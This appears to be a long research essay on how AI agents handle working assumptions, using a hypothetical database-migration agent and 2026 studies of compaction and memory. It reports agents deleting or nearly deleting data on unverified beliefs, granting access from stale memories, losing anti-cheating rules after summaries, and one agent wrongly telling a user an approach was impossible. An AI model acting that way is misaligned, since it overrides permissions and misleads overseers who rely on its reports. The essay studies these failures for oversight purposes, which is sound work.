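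The philosopher Adam Elga argued that no plausible rule can guide action when a person's credence is a range rather than a single number. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) illustrates the problem with two bets about tomorrow's weather. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But a person whose credence in rain ranges from 10 to 80 percent could refuse the first bet by treating rain as 80 percent likely, and then refuse the second by treating it as 10 percent likely. Each refusal looks reasonable by itself, but a person who makes both gives up a certain $5.

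Lennertz builds on a reply by Sarah Moss, who holds that people with imprecise credences must identify with one precise credence when they act. He argues that identifying with a credence means accepting, in Bratman's and Cohen's sense, that the probability has that value. If he is right, an agent that plans on imprecise credences still needs working assumptions. It can avoid assuming that the backup is complete, but it must then assume a specific probability that it is.

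Lennertz thinks that frequent, effortless switching between figures is irrational, because it defeats the purpose of accepting one. The migration agent could lose time this way if it used 0.99 to decide to skip the check, then used 0.8 to decide whether to copy the old tables, and spent three hours copying them. Using 0.99 throughout, it would have gone ahead without checking or copying, at an expected loss of 0.4 hours, while 0.8 would have led it to check first and copy only if necessary, at an expected loss of 1.1 hours.

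On Lennertz's account, rounding is acceptable when it makes the calculation easier and doesn't significantly affect the answer. He would let someone with a credence in rain between 51.073 and 54.924 percent plan a hike as though rain were 50 percent likely. The migration agent can safely round 0.88 to 0.9 on both days, but rounding 0.98 to 0.99 on day three would cut the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.4 hours and reverse the decision.

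### Ten assumptions at once

A three-day migration plan relies on other assumptions besides the backup, and the more it relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If the plan depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a credence of 0.9, the chance that all ten are true is only about 0.35.

The preface paradox is a similar puzzle, in which an author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. If believing something only requires a credence above 90 percent, the author may be entitled to both opinions. Dellsén calculates that this happens once a book contains 22 independent claims that are each 90 percent likely, because the chance that at least one is false then exceeds 90 percent.

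The agent may reason from all ten assumptions when it draws up the schedule, because accepting premises includes accepting what follows from them together. But if a manager asks how likely the migration is to go as planned, the agent should say about one in three.

An agent may combine assumptions in this way only if it made them for the same purpose. Bratman, in a passage that Lennertz quotes, says that what people accept in different contexts doesn't have to fit together. When the agent books a maintenance window, the cautious assumption is that the transfer will be slow and take ten hours. When it works out whether the transfer will overload the network, the cautious assumption is that the transfer will run at full speed and take four. Each assumption is sensible for its own purpose, but a list of facts that included both would contradict itself.

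The number of assumptions also affects which checks are worth making. Suppose 40 hours of work would be wasted if any of the ten assumptions were false, each check takes two hours, and the agent can fix any problem it finds without losing more time. The chance that at least one assumption is false is 0.65, so the expected loss without checks is 0.65 × 40, or about 26 hours. Checking only one assumption saves about 1.5 hours, because at least one of the other nine is probably false, so the work would be wasted anyway. An agent that considered one check at a time would make none, even though checking all ten would take 20 hours and save about 26. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database would test many of the assumptions at once, and would probably take less time than ten separate checks.

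The figure of 0.35 depends on the assumptions being independent. If the agent took all ten from the same page of documentation, they might be true or false together, depending on whether the page was up to date. The chance that all ten hold would then be 0.9, and the agent would only need to check the page's date.

### When to reopen a settled question

An agent that spent half a minute redoing these sums before every action would spend more than eight hours on them over a thousand actions. In Bratman's theory, people avoid this work by considering only options that fit their existing plans, but they can still reopen a settled question.

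In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. A component called the filter override detects options that conflict with the plan but deserve consideration, and passes them on for full deliberation, which may change the plan. The override must require less computation than deliberation, since otherwise the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It can therefore only approximate what deliberation would conclude, and will sometimes trigger needless deliberation or miss an option that deserved it.

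Researchers compared such policies in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear while the agent is working, so it has to decide whether to continue with its current hole or switch to another. Pollack and Ringuette (1990) made their agent reconsider whenever another hole was worth more than its current target by a set margin. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) varied how often the agent reconsidered. When the grid changed slowly, agents that finished with a hole before reconsidering did better, because they wasted no time deliberating. When it changed very fast, the best agents reconsidered at every clock tick.

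A timer is a crude trigger for the migration agent, which should stop on day three mainly because its next step is irreversible. A more recent proposal for artificial agents fits this case better. The agent reconsiders when an alternative is much better than the current plan in some respect it can judge with almost no computation, such as a hole's value or distance in Tileworld. It doesn't have to work out which is better overall. An agent heading for a hole worth five points would reconsider on seeing one worth seven if the margin it required was less than two points.

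For the migration agent, a suitable respect would be how much the next step could destroy. Deleting the tables immediately puts 40 hours of work at risk, and testing the backup first puts almost nothing at risk. With a margin of five hours, the agent would stop and do the sum on day three but not on day one. (Five hours is also the loss at which a half-hour check becomes worthwhile, given a credence of 0.9.)

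Bratman thinks people usually reconsider their plans out of habit, without deliberating about whether to, and that this is rational if the habits are reasonable. Stopping before every deletion would be a reasonable habit for an agent, but it wouldn't be enough to save the data in the migration. When the agent stops on day three and looks through its notes for anything unconfirmed, it finds everything written down as fact.

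### Developers' written guidance

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate," as listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, and a model may depart from them when the context implies that it should. A later version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wanted the model to consider which actions were sensitive to assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask questions as appropriate.

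It is harder for an agent to ask questions during a long task, because the user may be asleep. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, states that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. This is roughly what the checking rule recommends, since it lets an agent assume freely when a mistake would do little harm but requires care otherwise.

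OpenAI revised the Spec again in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a model should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The new text also forbids a model to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". The migration agent may well predict that the administrator would approve the deletion, but under this guidance it couldn't record that prediction as an approval.

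Most of this concerns assumptions about what people want. The agent's assumption about the backup is different, because the instruction to move the database and delete the old tables could be clear even if the backup had a gap. The Spec's general principle of honesty is more relevant here. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, which would rule out the agent telling a manager that the backup was complete when it had only assumed this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but doesn't specify whether this includes premises that a model introduced itself.

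The October version directly prescribes one working assumption, that the side effects of a model's actions are real. The model must act on this assumption even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This resembles Bratman's builder, who budgets for the highest costs whether or not he expects them. A model that mistakes a real database for a test might destroy it, which is much worse than being needlessly careful in a test. The model must therefore plan on the database being real, even if it assigns that a low probability. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all of an action's effects, not only its side effects. He also regrets that OpenAI lets users override the broader principle of controlling and communicating side effects.

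Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deleting a database with no backup would be an obvious case. A harder case is an agent that is 98 percent sure of its backup, with 40 hours of work at stake. Its expected loss from going ahead without checking is 0.8 hours, so it should still spend half an hour checking. An agent instructed to seek clarification "as needed" has to work that out for itself.

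## Can a language-model agent be said to believe or to assume anything?

By the third morning, the migration agent treats it as an established fact that the backup covers everything. Saying so means something only if an observer could find out that the description was wrong. Otherwise, if two overseers disagreed about whether the agent was still assuming this or was convinced of it, nothing the agent did would settle who was right. We would usually just ask a person, and trust that the answer matches both their behaviour and what is going on in their head. A language model's answers, actions and internal activity don't always match, and some philosophers doubt that a model has beliefs at all.

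In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so experiments alone may not settle them.

### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

Many researchers attribute a belief to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) takes this view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In its example, a programmer decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it "thinks" the project uses one packaging tool when the project uses another, so the programmer names the right tool in the prompt and tries again. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls such states quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer,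 whether or not it really believes anything.

Predictable behaviour is not enough to show that an agent has beliefs, since a clock is predictable too. In the experiment described below, Smolin and Wilder therefore test whether a single degree of confidence explains many different choices. Wilder argues elsewhere that attributing beliefs requires some standard of rationality, because strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour.

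Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. For the best models, the answer to a direct request for a probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

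So capable models have something that works much like a credence, at least for one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

Other researchers also look for beliefs inside the model. To count an internal state as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require it to be accurate, to cohere with other such states, to work the same way across topics, and to guide what the model does. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that altering a model's internal activity along the directions that separate true from false statements reliably changed its behaviour, though they found only moderate coherence.

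### Belief as part of a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model resembles an author. By learning to predict text, the model learns to simulate the people and characters in it, and later training refines one character, the Assistant, whom users talk to. In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know. It makes sense to discuss Linda's beliefs and, by the same reasoning, the Assistant's, but the paper warns that attributing beliefs to the model itself may be "fraught".

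Claude gave some support to their view when, asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A human character would naturally say this, though it would be a bizarre belief for a computer program to hold about itself.

Experiments on role-play also suggest that a model can make claims in character without otherwise treating them as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and state beliefs of the time that are now known to be false. They used a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, training a model on 300 answers in character raised the outdated claims' score by only 0.05. The model identified itself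 as the character 98 percent of the time, but it defended the claims only 14 percent of the time when told that many experts disagreed. A more thorough kind of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 percent of the time.

The migration agent could sound more certain for a similarly shallow reason. If it were instructed to write like a confident senior engineer, it might drop the hedges from its reports but still treat the backup as unconfirmed.

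Philosophers disagree about whether such a character has a mind. Jonathan Birch argues that the character is an illusion, partly because several models may take turns producing it. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

### Does the word "belief" mislead?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a sceptical answer based on how models learn. At every stage, training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about statistical correlations between tokens. On this view, an agent that writes "backup covers all tables" expresses no belief about a backup.

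But a training goal doesn't fully determine what a model learns to meet it. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding how to multiply. An agent's text also has direct effects in the world that a chatbot's often doesn't, because the program carries out the agent's commands and deletes the tables. Even a sceptic needs some way to describe why the agent deletes the tables after reading one note but would have stopped to check after reading another.

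Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a possibility that bears more directly on working assumptions: models may accept things, in Bratman's sense, without ever believing them. Like beliefs, acceptances guide output, occur across subjects and have to be consistent to some degree, so many internal states would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria whether they were beliefs or acceptances. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones is too coarse to distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede suggest changing the context and the stakes instead, since an acceptance may change with them but a belief should not.

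If models accept claims but never believe them in the philosophers' sense, then the migration agent's assumption became an acceptance with no limits on where it applied. The deletion would be just as dangerous, and an overseer would look for the same change in behaviour.

### Saying, acting and encoding

"The agent believes the backup is complete" could refer to what the agent says when asked, what its actions presuppose, or what its internal activity encodes. If it deletes the old tables without copying them first, for example, its action presupposes that the backup is complete, whatever the agent says. In the role-playing models, what the models said differed from what a probe could read from their internal activity. Models' actions can also contradict what they say.

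In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key to open a door. In three failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately about the same position, that the way was blocked. The model's preferred move changed 682 times as it reasoned, but the correctness of its answers about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases, so it rarely switched moves because it had corrected a mistake about where things were.

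The model's actions didn't neatly match what it encoded either. Before the model reasoned, a probe could place it within one square of its true position 96 percent of the time. After it reasoned, the probe could do so 61 percent of the time, but the model's moves fitted the probe's readings better.

The text the model was reading had a much clearer effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct, it usually switched to that move. It switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when it had given its original choice a probability of at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10 percent of all cases. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen move worked 3.6 percent of the time, no better than a random push. The researchers tried only a few ways of editing this activity, so others might work.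 Still, an agent that reads "backup covers all tables" in its own notes may well act on that sentence, whatever a probe of its internal activity would find.

Smith and colleagues think agents could provide better evidence of belief than chatbots do. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard to say which statement to count as its belief. If the migration agent told a manager that the backup was complete but quietly made a copy before deleting anything, the copy would be good evidence that the agent wasn't sure the backup was complete.

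### Is the believer the model, the run or the run with its notes?

Thousands of companies may be using the same model at once, some with complete backups and some without. The model learned nothing about this particular backup in training, so the belief about it probably doesn't belong to the model in general.

A single run is a better candidate for what holds a belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for several probabilities after each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Runs of the same model therefore have much in common, but each can also reach its own view.

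*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defends a version of this answer. It holds that the candidate for a mind is the model as it works through one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on the internal results it computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, 64,000 connections link the prediction made at token 101 to these earlier results. Chalmers prefers the thread, which can continue even if a different model takes over the conversation.

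This matters in practice when compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary. The internal results the model computed from the old text are lost too, and the model has to work from the summary. By Beckmann and Butlin's reasoning, the agent before compaction and the agent after it are less closely connected than two stages of an unbroken conversation.

For tracking assumptions, the most useful unit is the run together with its notes. The notes and summaries link the first evening's work to the third morning's, and an overseer who questioned the model without them would learn nothing about how it regards the backup. The run and its notes don't have to form a mind for us to treat them as a unit.

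### A working test

An agent treats a proposition as a belief if it

- states it without qualification when someone asks for another purpose,
- relies on it in new contexts,
- does not list it among the things to check, and
- cites it as support for other claims.

It treats the proposition as a working assumption if it would still say, when asked, that it adopted it for planning.

People who hold any of the positions above can use this test. They will disagree about whether it detects a real belief, a character's belief or only a pattern in behaviour.

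The first sign requires the agent to assert the proposition, not just repeat the words. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Someone who asserts this sounds absurd, because asserting something implies that you believe it. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, the 12 models tested accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading aloud. Likewise, if a manager asks the migration agent to read out its notes, "backup covers all tables" is evidence only of what the notes contain. But if an auditor asks which systems have complete backups and the agent names this one, it has asserted that the backup is complete.

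The table applies the test to the migration agent, with the answers it would plausibly give.

| | First evening | Second day, after the summary | Third morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An auditor asks whether the backup is complete** | "Probably, but unconfirmed" | Could go either way | "Yes" |
| **Another team asks to wipe the old server** | Asks them to wait | Could go either way | Agrees, because of the backup |
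| **Coverage is on the list of things to check** | Yes | No | No |
| **Coverage supports other claims** | Only within the plan | "No separate copy needed" | "The tables are safe to delete" |
| **Someone asks why it takes coverage for granted** | "To get started" | Perhaps "I'm relying on it" | "It's a fact about the old system" |
| **Result** | Working assumption | Unclear | Belief |

It is unclear whether, on the second day, the agent believes that the backup covers all tables or only assumes it, because the summary contains both "relying on nightly backup" and, in brackets, "covers all tables". If asked, the agent might hedge on one attempt and answer without qualification on the next. An overseer could put the same question to several copies of the run, but an even split in the answers would still leave this unclear.

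Asking the agent can also change its answer. On the third morning, the question "Did you confirm this or assume it?" might prompt the agent to search its full log, find no check and correctly report an assumption, even though it was about to delete the tables a minute earlier. It's therefore better to start with a question that doesn't hint at the problem, and to ask it in a copy of the run so that it doesn't affect the original.

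The test also has trouble with assumptions that the agent never put into words. Suppose the agent relies throughout on both systems recording times in the same time zone and never plans to check this, but also never states or cites it. If someone asked, it might say "I assumed so", although it had never decided to assume it.

Sometimes the two halves of the test conflict. An agent might tell the auditor flatly that the backup is complete, then admit when asked directly that it only assumed this to get started. Before a deletion, an overseer should care most about whether the agent is acting as if the backup's completeness is a fact or an assumption.

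An agent that had restored the backup and counted the tables would also pass the test for belief on the third morning, as it should. So to show that an assumption has hardened, an overseer also has to look at what the agent learned in between.

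## What happens to an assumption when an agent's history is compressed?

Between the first evening and the third morning, the migration agent's note about the backup became a line in a summary and then an entry in a list of facts. Several studies from 2026 measured how such rewriting changes a claim and how agents then act on it.

### How a warning drops out

On the first evening, the warning was in ordinary words: "assuming for now" and "confirm before deleting anything". Overnight, a model had to shorten the history while keeping what the agent would need to continue. The agent needed to know on the second day that it wasn't making a separate copy, but it wouldn't need the reminder to confirm until the third. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that summaries lose constraints because an agent can continue without them, even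 though it needs them to continue correctly.

Hedges are also easy to cut. Removing "assuming for now that" from the note saves four words, and the sentence is still about the same backup.

Models tend to make claims sound more certain even when they have no need to save space. For *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. In one report, chronic lung disease was a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase simply attributed the space to the disease. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences over and over, it had raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after one round and 40 percent after five. Changes to the prompt reduced the problem but didn't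 remove it. (Another model judged which version sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human reader better than a typical individual reader did.)

At the next step, storage, many memory products have a model extract short statements from a conversation so that a later session can use each one without reading the rest. This format suits a statement like "Backup covers all tables", but not one whose status is clear only from the surrounding conversation.

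Finally, the agent retrieves the statement, usually without the conversation it came from. Memory stores often search by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that hedging hardly affects this comparison. On a scale where identical texts score 1, "Alice is probably an admin" scored 0.91 against "Alice's clearance is admin", while a flat paraphrase scored 0.90. If a store held both a hedged and a flat version of a claim, the similarity scores would do little to rank the hedged one first.

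### How much compaction loses

For *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026), Zahn and Chana had Claude summarise 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their original length. Claude could answer 40 percent of questions about the facts using the summary. For the other 60 percent, it said it didn't have the information, and it never made up an answer.

Claude was less open about missing rules. Zahn and Chana also planted 20 project constraints in a long simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. Compaction left 91 percent of the constraints after one round, 62 percent after two, and 46 percent after three. Claude kept working confidently and broke the rules it had lost. An agent asked about a particular drug can notice that the answer is missing, but one that has lost the retry limit just writes the usual three. The migration agent is in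 a similar position on the third day, because nothing about deleting a table prompts it to ask who confirmed the backup.

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between users and coding agents and picked out 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary left out 19 percent of them. It left out only about 6 percent of the requirements for what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files are unlikely to contain an instruction such as "ask me before changing the tests".

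In another experiment, agents worked on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, one of which forbade internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, although the prompt for the summary included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, nothing restores it to the agent's context. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

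Compacting more often did not measurably change the task scores of the two models with million-token context windows. A developer who watched only the scores therefore could not tell that rules were disappearing.

"Confirm before deleting anything" is an instruction about how to work, but the agent gave it to itself, and Salle and colleagues counted only instructions from users. A summary can also add permission that nobody gave, though this seems to be rarer. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found an unsupported authorisation in 0.1 percent of the summaries written by one small model and 1.3 percent of those written by another.

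### A true remark that goes out of date

Kwon studied what happens when an agent relies on a memory that is no longer correct. Five models played agents making two kinds of decisions constructed for the study. In one, the agent compared a person's clearance with what a resource required, then granted the request, denied it or referred it to someone else. In the other, it approved or denied expenses against a remaining budget.

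For the access decisions, Kwon wrote sessions in which someone mentions early on that Alice is now an administrator, and the conversation then moves on. Alice later goes back to being a viewer, the lowest access level. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, processed each session and stored what they extracted. When the session included her return to viewer, both products recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When her return to viewer happened outside the session, both products kept an entry such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem.

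The remark was true when someone made it, and the stored entry is dated. But the entry is worded as a settled fact, and nothing in it suggests that the agent should check whether it still holds.

Kwon tested whether the rewriting was responsible by comparing the two products with a control that saved every message word for word. Both products turned a passing remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement every time, and the control never did. Changing the model that extracted the facts made little difference, since each of four models turned at least four of five remarks into flat statements.

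The test counted a memory as flat if it gave Alice's clearance without any sign that someone had said so. The remarks Kwon lists are casual, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday," but they contain no "probably" or "I think". This part of the study therefore mostly shows that the products omit that a claim came from someone's remark, not that they delete explicit doubt.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a follow-up, gives a clearer example of lost doubt. When the product mem0 was given the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg," it stored that she had been promoted around late July or early August 2026. The stored version added a date and no longer said that the claim was a rumour. Kwon's automatic checker flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 wrote from similarly hedged remarks, though about one in four of its flags is a false alarm.

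The wording of the doubt also matters. Kwon tested the same kind of claim on Zep, a store that keeps facts in a graph and updates them over time. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as fact in 12 attempts, but it recorded 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims that named a speaker as fact.

Losing a qualification is only one way a memory can become misleading, and in some settings it is rare. Kwon sorted misleading memories by cause. Lost qualifications accounted for 11 of the 20 memories drawn from conversations written to contain hearsay, but only 2 of the 29 drawn from business emails. The other 27 email memories contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. An agent that plans under uncertainty writes many tentative notes, so lost qualifications may be about as common in its memory as in the hearsay conversations, but nobody has measured this.

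A second model doesn't reliably catch a dropped qualification. When asked whether a memory would mislead a later reader, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 that Kwon had marked as misleading. It explained that the memory had captured the "core fact". This was usually correct, but having the core fact also makes the qualification seem safe to drop.

### Which wordings agents act on

Kwon put different versions of the claim about Alice directly into the agents' prompts to separate the effect of wording from that of storage. The table shows the share of requests that each agent wrongly granted when Alice was really a viewer.

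| Wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Alice's clearance is admin"** | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| **"reportedly an admin"** | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| **"probably an admin"** | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| **"rumor has it"** | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| **"recorded but never verified"** | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

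The 81 percent figure recurs because of the mix of requests. Agents that read the unhedged claim granted everything an administrator could have and refused only what required an owner. They usually gave hedged claims less weight, but "reportedly" had almost no effect. Naming an ordinary user as the source also helped little, except with Haiku.

The agents gave different reasons for acting on a claim qualified by "reportedly". GPT-4o mini and Llama ignored the word and reasoned as though Alice were an administrator. In 18 of 19 cases, Sonnet pointed out that nobody had verified her clearance, then granted the request anyway. By the working test for belief and assumption, Sonnet still held the claim as an assumption. It erred by relying on that assumption for a decision that called for a check, so keeping the warning in the record wouldn't have been enough.

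Three of these five models date from 2024, and more capable models read hedges better. GPT-5.4 never wrongly granted a request based on a claim hedged with "probably", "may" or "might", and wrongly granted only 5 percent of those based on hearsay. But even a model that reads hedges well can't take into account one that an earlier summary removed.

### Warnings, instructions and second sources

An obvious remedy is to attach a warning to the memory. Kwon tested two warnings separately. The first was a tag marking the memory as recorded earlier and never checked, and the second was an instruction not to trust the memory and to refer any decision that depended on it to someone else. Kwon also ran the agents with a correct memory to see whether the warnings stopped them from making decisions they should have made.

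| | Wrong grants when the memory is wrong | Needless referrals when the memory is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat memory** | 77% | 0% |
| **"Unverified" tag** | 18% to 77%, depending on the model | 0% to 74%, depending on the model |
| **Instruction to distrust** | 0% | 100% |
| **Second source to check** | 0% | 0% |

The tag had no effect on GPT-4o mini and Qwen. It made Haiku more careful, but Haiku also referred 74 percent of the decisions it could have made correctly. Kwon thinks tags fail because they leave the confident sentence next to them intact. The instruction to distrust prevented every wrong grant in this task, but it did so by making the agents refer every decision, so it is of little use to a company that wants agents to do the work.

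When the agents could check a second source, a staff directory, they could tell good memories from bad ones. The three models that Kwon tested granted the legitimate requests and refused the others. The migration agent could do the equivalent by restoring the backup and counting the tables. The directory in the experiment was always right, though, and a real one could be out of date too.

Kwon also changed the extraction prompt to keep any hedge or attribution in the stored statement. This cut wrong grants on hedged hearsay from 45 to 10 percent, and the agents still acted on claims the original speaker had made confidently.

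These results come from one independent researcher, Kwon, who wrote the scenarios and used only about a dozen in most tests. The remembered clearance was usually the only basis for the decision, which makes an agent's reliance on it easy to see but is less typical of real work. Kwon also turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the percentages are exact for these scenarios but don't estimate how often the failure happens elsewhere.

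### Recording doubt in a separate field

If models drop hedges because they look like padding, it may help to make them look like content. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) proposed writing each memory in four fields:

```
CLAIM:     the statement itself
SOURCE:    the person or record behind it
CERTAINTY: asserted | hedged | rumor | unverified
AS_OF:     the time the statement applies to
```

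The third field is a certainty label, which marks how certain the writer is of a recorded claim. Some languages similarly require speakers to mark whether they saw a fact, inferred it or heard it from someone. In English that information is optional, so it is easy to cut.

Kwon tested the idea by writing each of 60 claims in two ways. One version gave the source and certainty in labelled fields, and the other gave the same words in brackets after the claim. A model had to compress each note, along with seven unrelated ones, into at most 25 words or at most 12. A model that saw only the compressed text then judged whether the claim appeared as a fact, appeared with its qualification, or was missing.

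| | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 30.3% kept the qualification | 14.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 56.1% | 40.8% |

With Haiku, the fields did better on 37 claims and worse on 2; with Sonnet, they did better on 30 and worse on 8. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and got nearly the same difference. This matters because an earlier set of ten claims, all about office projects, had shown no clear effect.

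Brackets also led more often to the dangerous outcome, a claim without its qualification. With the 25-word limit, Haiku kept 28 percent of the bracketed claims as flat facts, compared with 11 percent of the labelled ones. It dropped about half of the claims in both versions, but for the migration agent, that could be safer than keeping them as facts. If its notes didn't mention the backup, it would have to check before deleting anything.

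The labels themselves helped on both models. When Kwon instead added an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed version, making it longer than the labelled one, the qualification survived no more often. Full sentences such as "This came from the sales team. It is unconfirmed" may work about as well as fields, since Kwon couldn't detect a difference. Fields have the advantage that a simple program can check whether someone filled them in.

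The format did worst on claims whose sources disagreed. If the sales team thinks the Helsinki office handles a client and the account plan lists Berlin, the writer has to fit both into one SOURCE field. The format also had only a small advantage when the model had plenty of space. At the tight limits, Haiku lost the qualification in about 70 percent of cases even with fields.

A more serious gap is that Kwon measured whether a reader could still see the doubt, not whether an agent would act on it. "CERTAINTY: unverified" beside a flat claim closely resembles the "unverified" tag that some agents ignored in the access decisions. Until someone tests the fields in decisions like those, there is more reason to think they carry a warning through compaction than to think an agent will heed it.

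### When a settled decision is lost

Compaction can also reopen a question the agent had already settled. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a case from the records of a coding session. A user had complained that text copied from Pi, the program running the agent, came out with stray line breaks and spaces. The agent worked out that an add-on could intercept Pi's copy function and clean the text. It decided to do this, but stated the decision only in its reasoning.

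The agent had worked out how to intercept the copy function, but the first compaction of its history removed that reasoning before it had written any code for the add-on. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was no way to intercept the function. It rediscovered the method only when the user pushed back.

Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three compaction methods and 15 times without compaction.

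| Method | What the agent had afterwards | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **No compaction** | Its full history | 15 of 15 |
| **transparent-compact-pi** | Its own visible remarks word for word, and a tool that could recover earlier reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| **Pi's default** | A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| **pi-vcc** | A digest of the session and its most recent part | 12 of 35 |

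The model that wrote Pi's default summaries couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so it had no record of the decision. In 26 of the 35 summaries, it stated flatly that an add-on couldn't do what the agent had just worked out how to do, when it could have left the question open. Some agents then mistook this claim for their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copy, although no agent had confirmed this.

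Most of the agents knew that they were working from a summary. Twelve of the 35 checked something in it, nearly always a detail about trailing spaces that a quick test could settle. They rarely checked the much more important claim that the approach was impossible.

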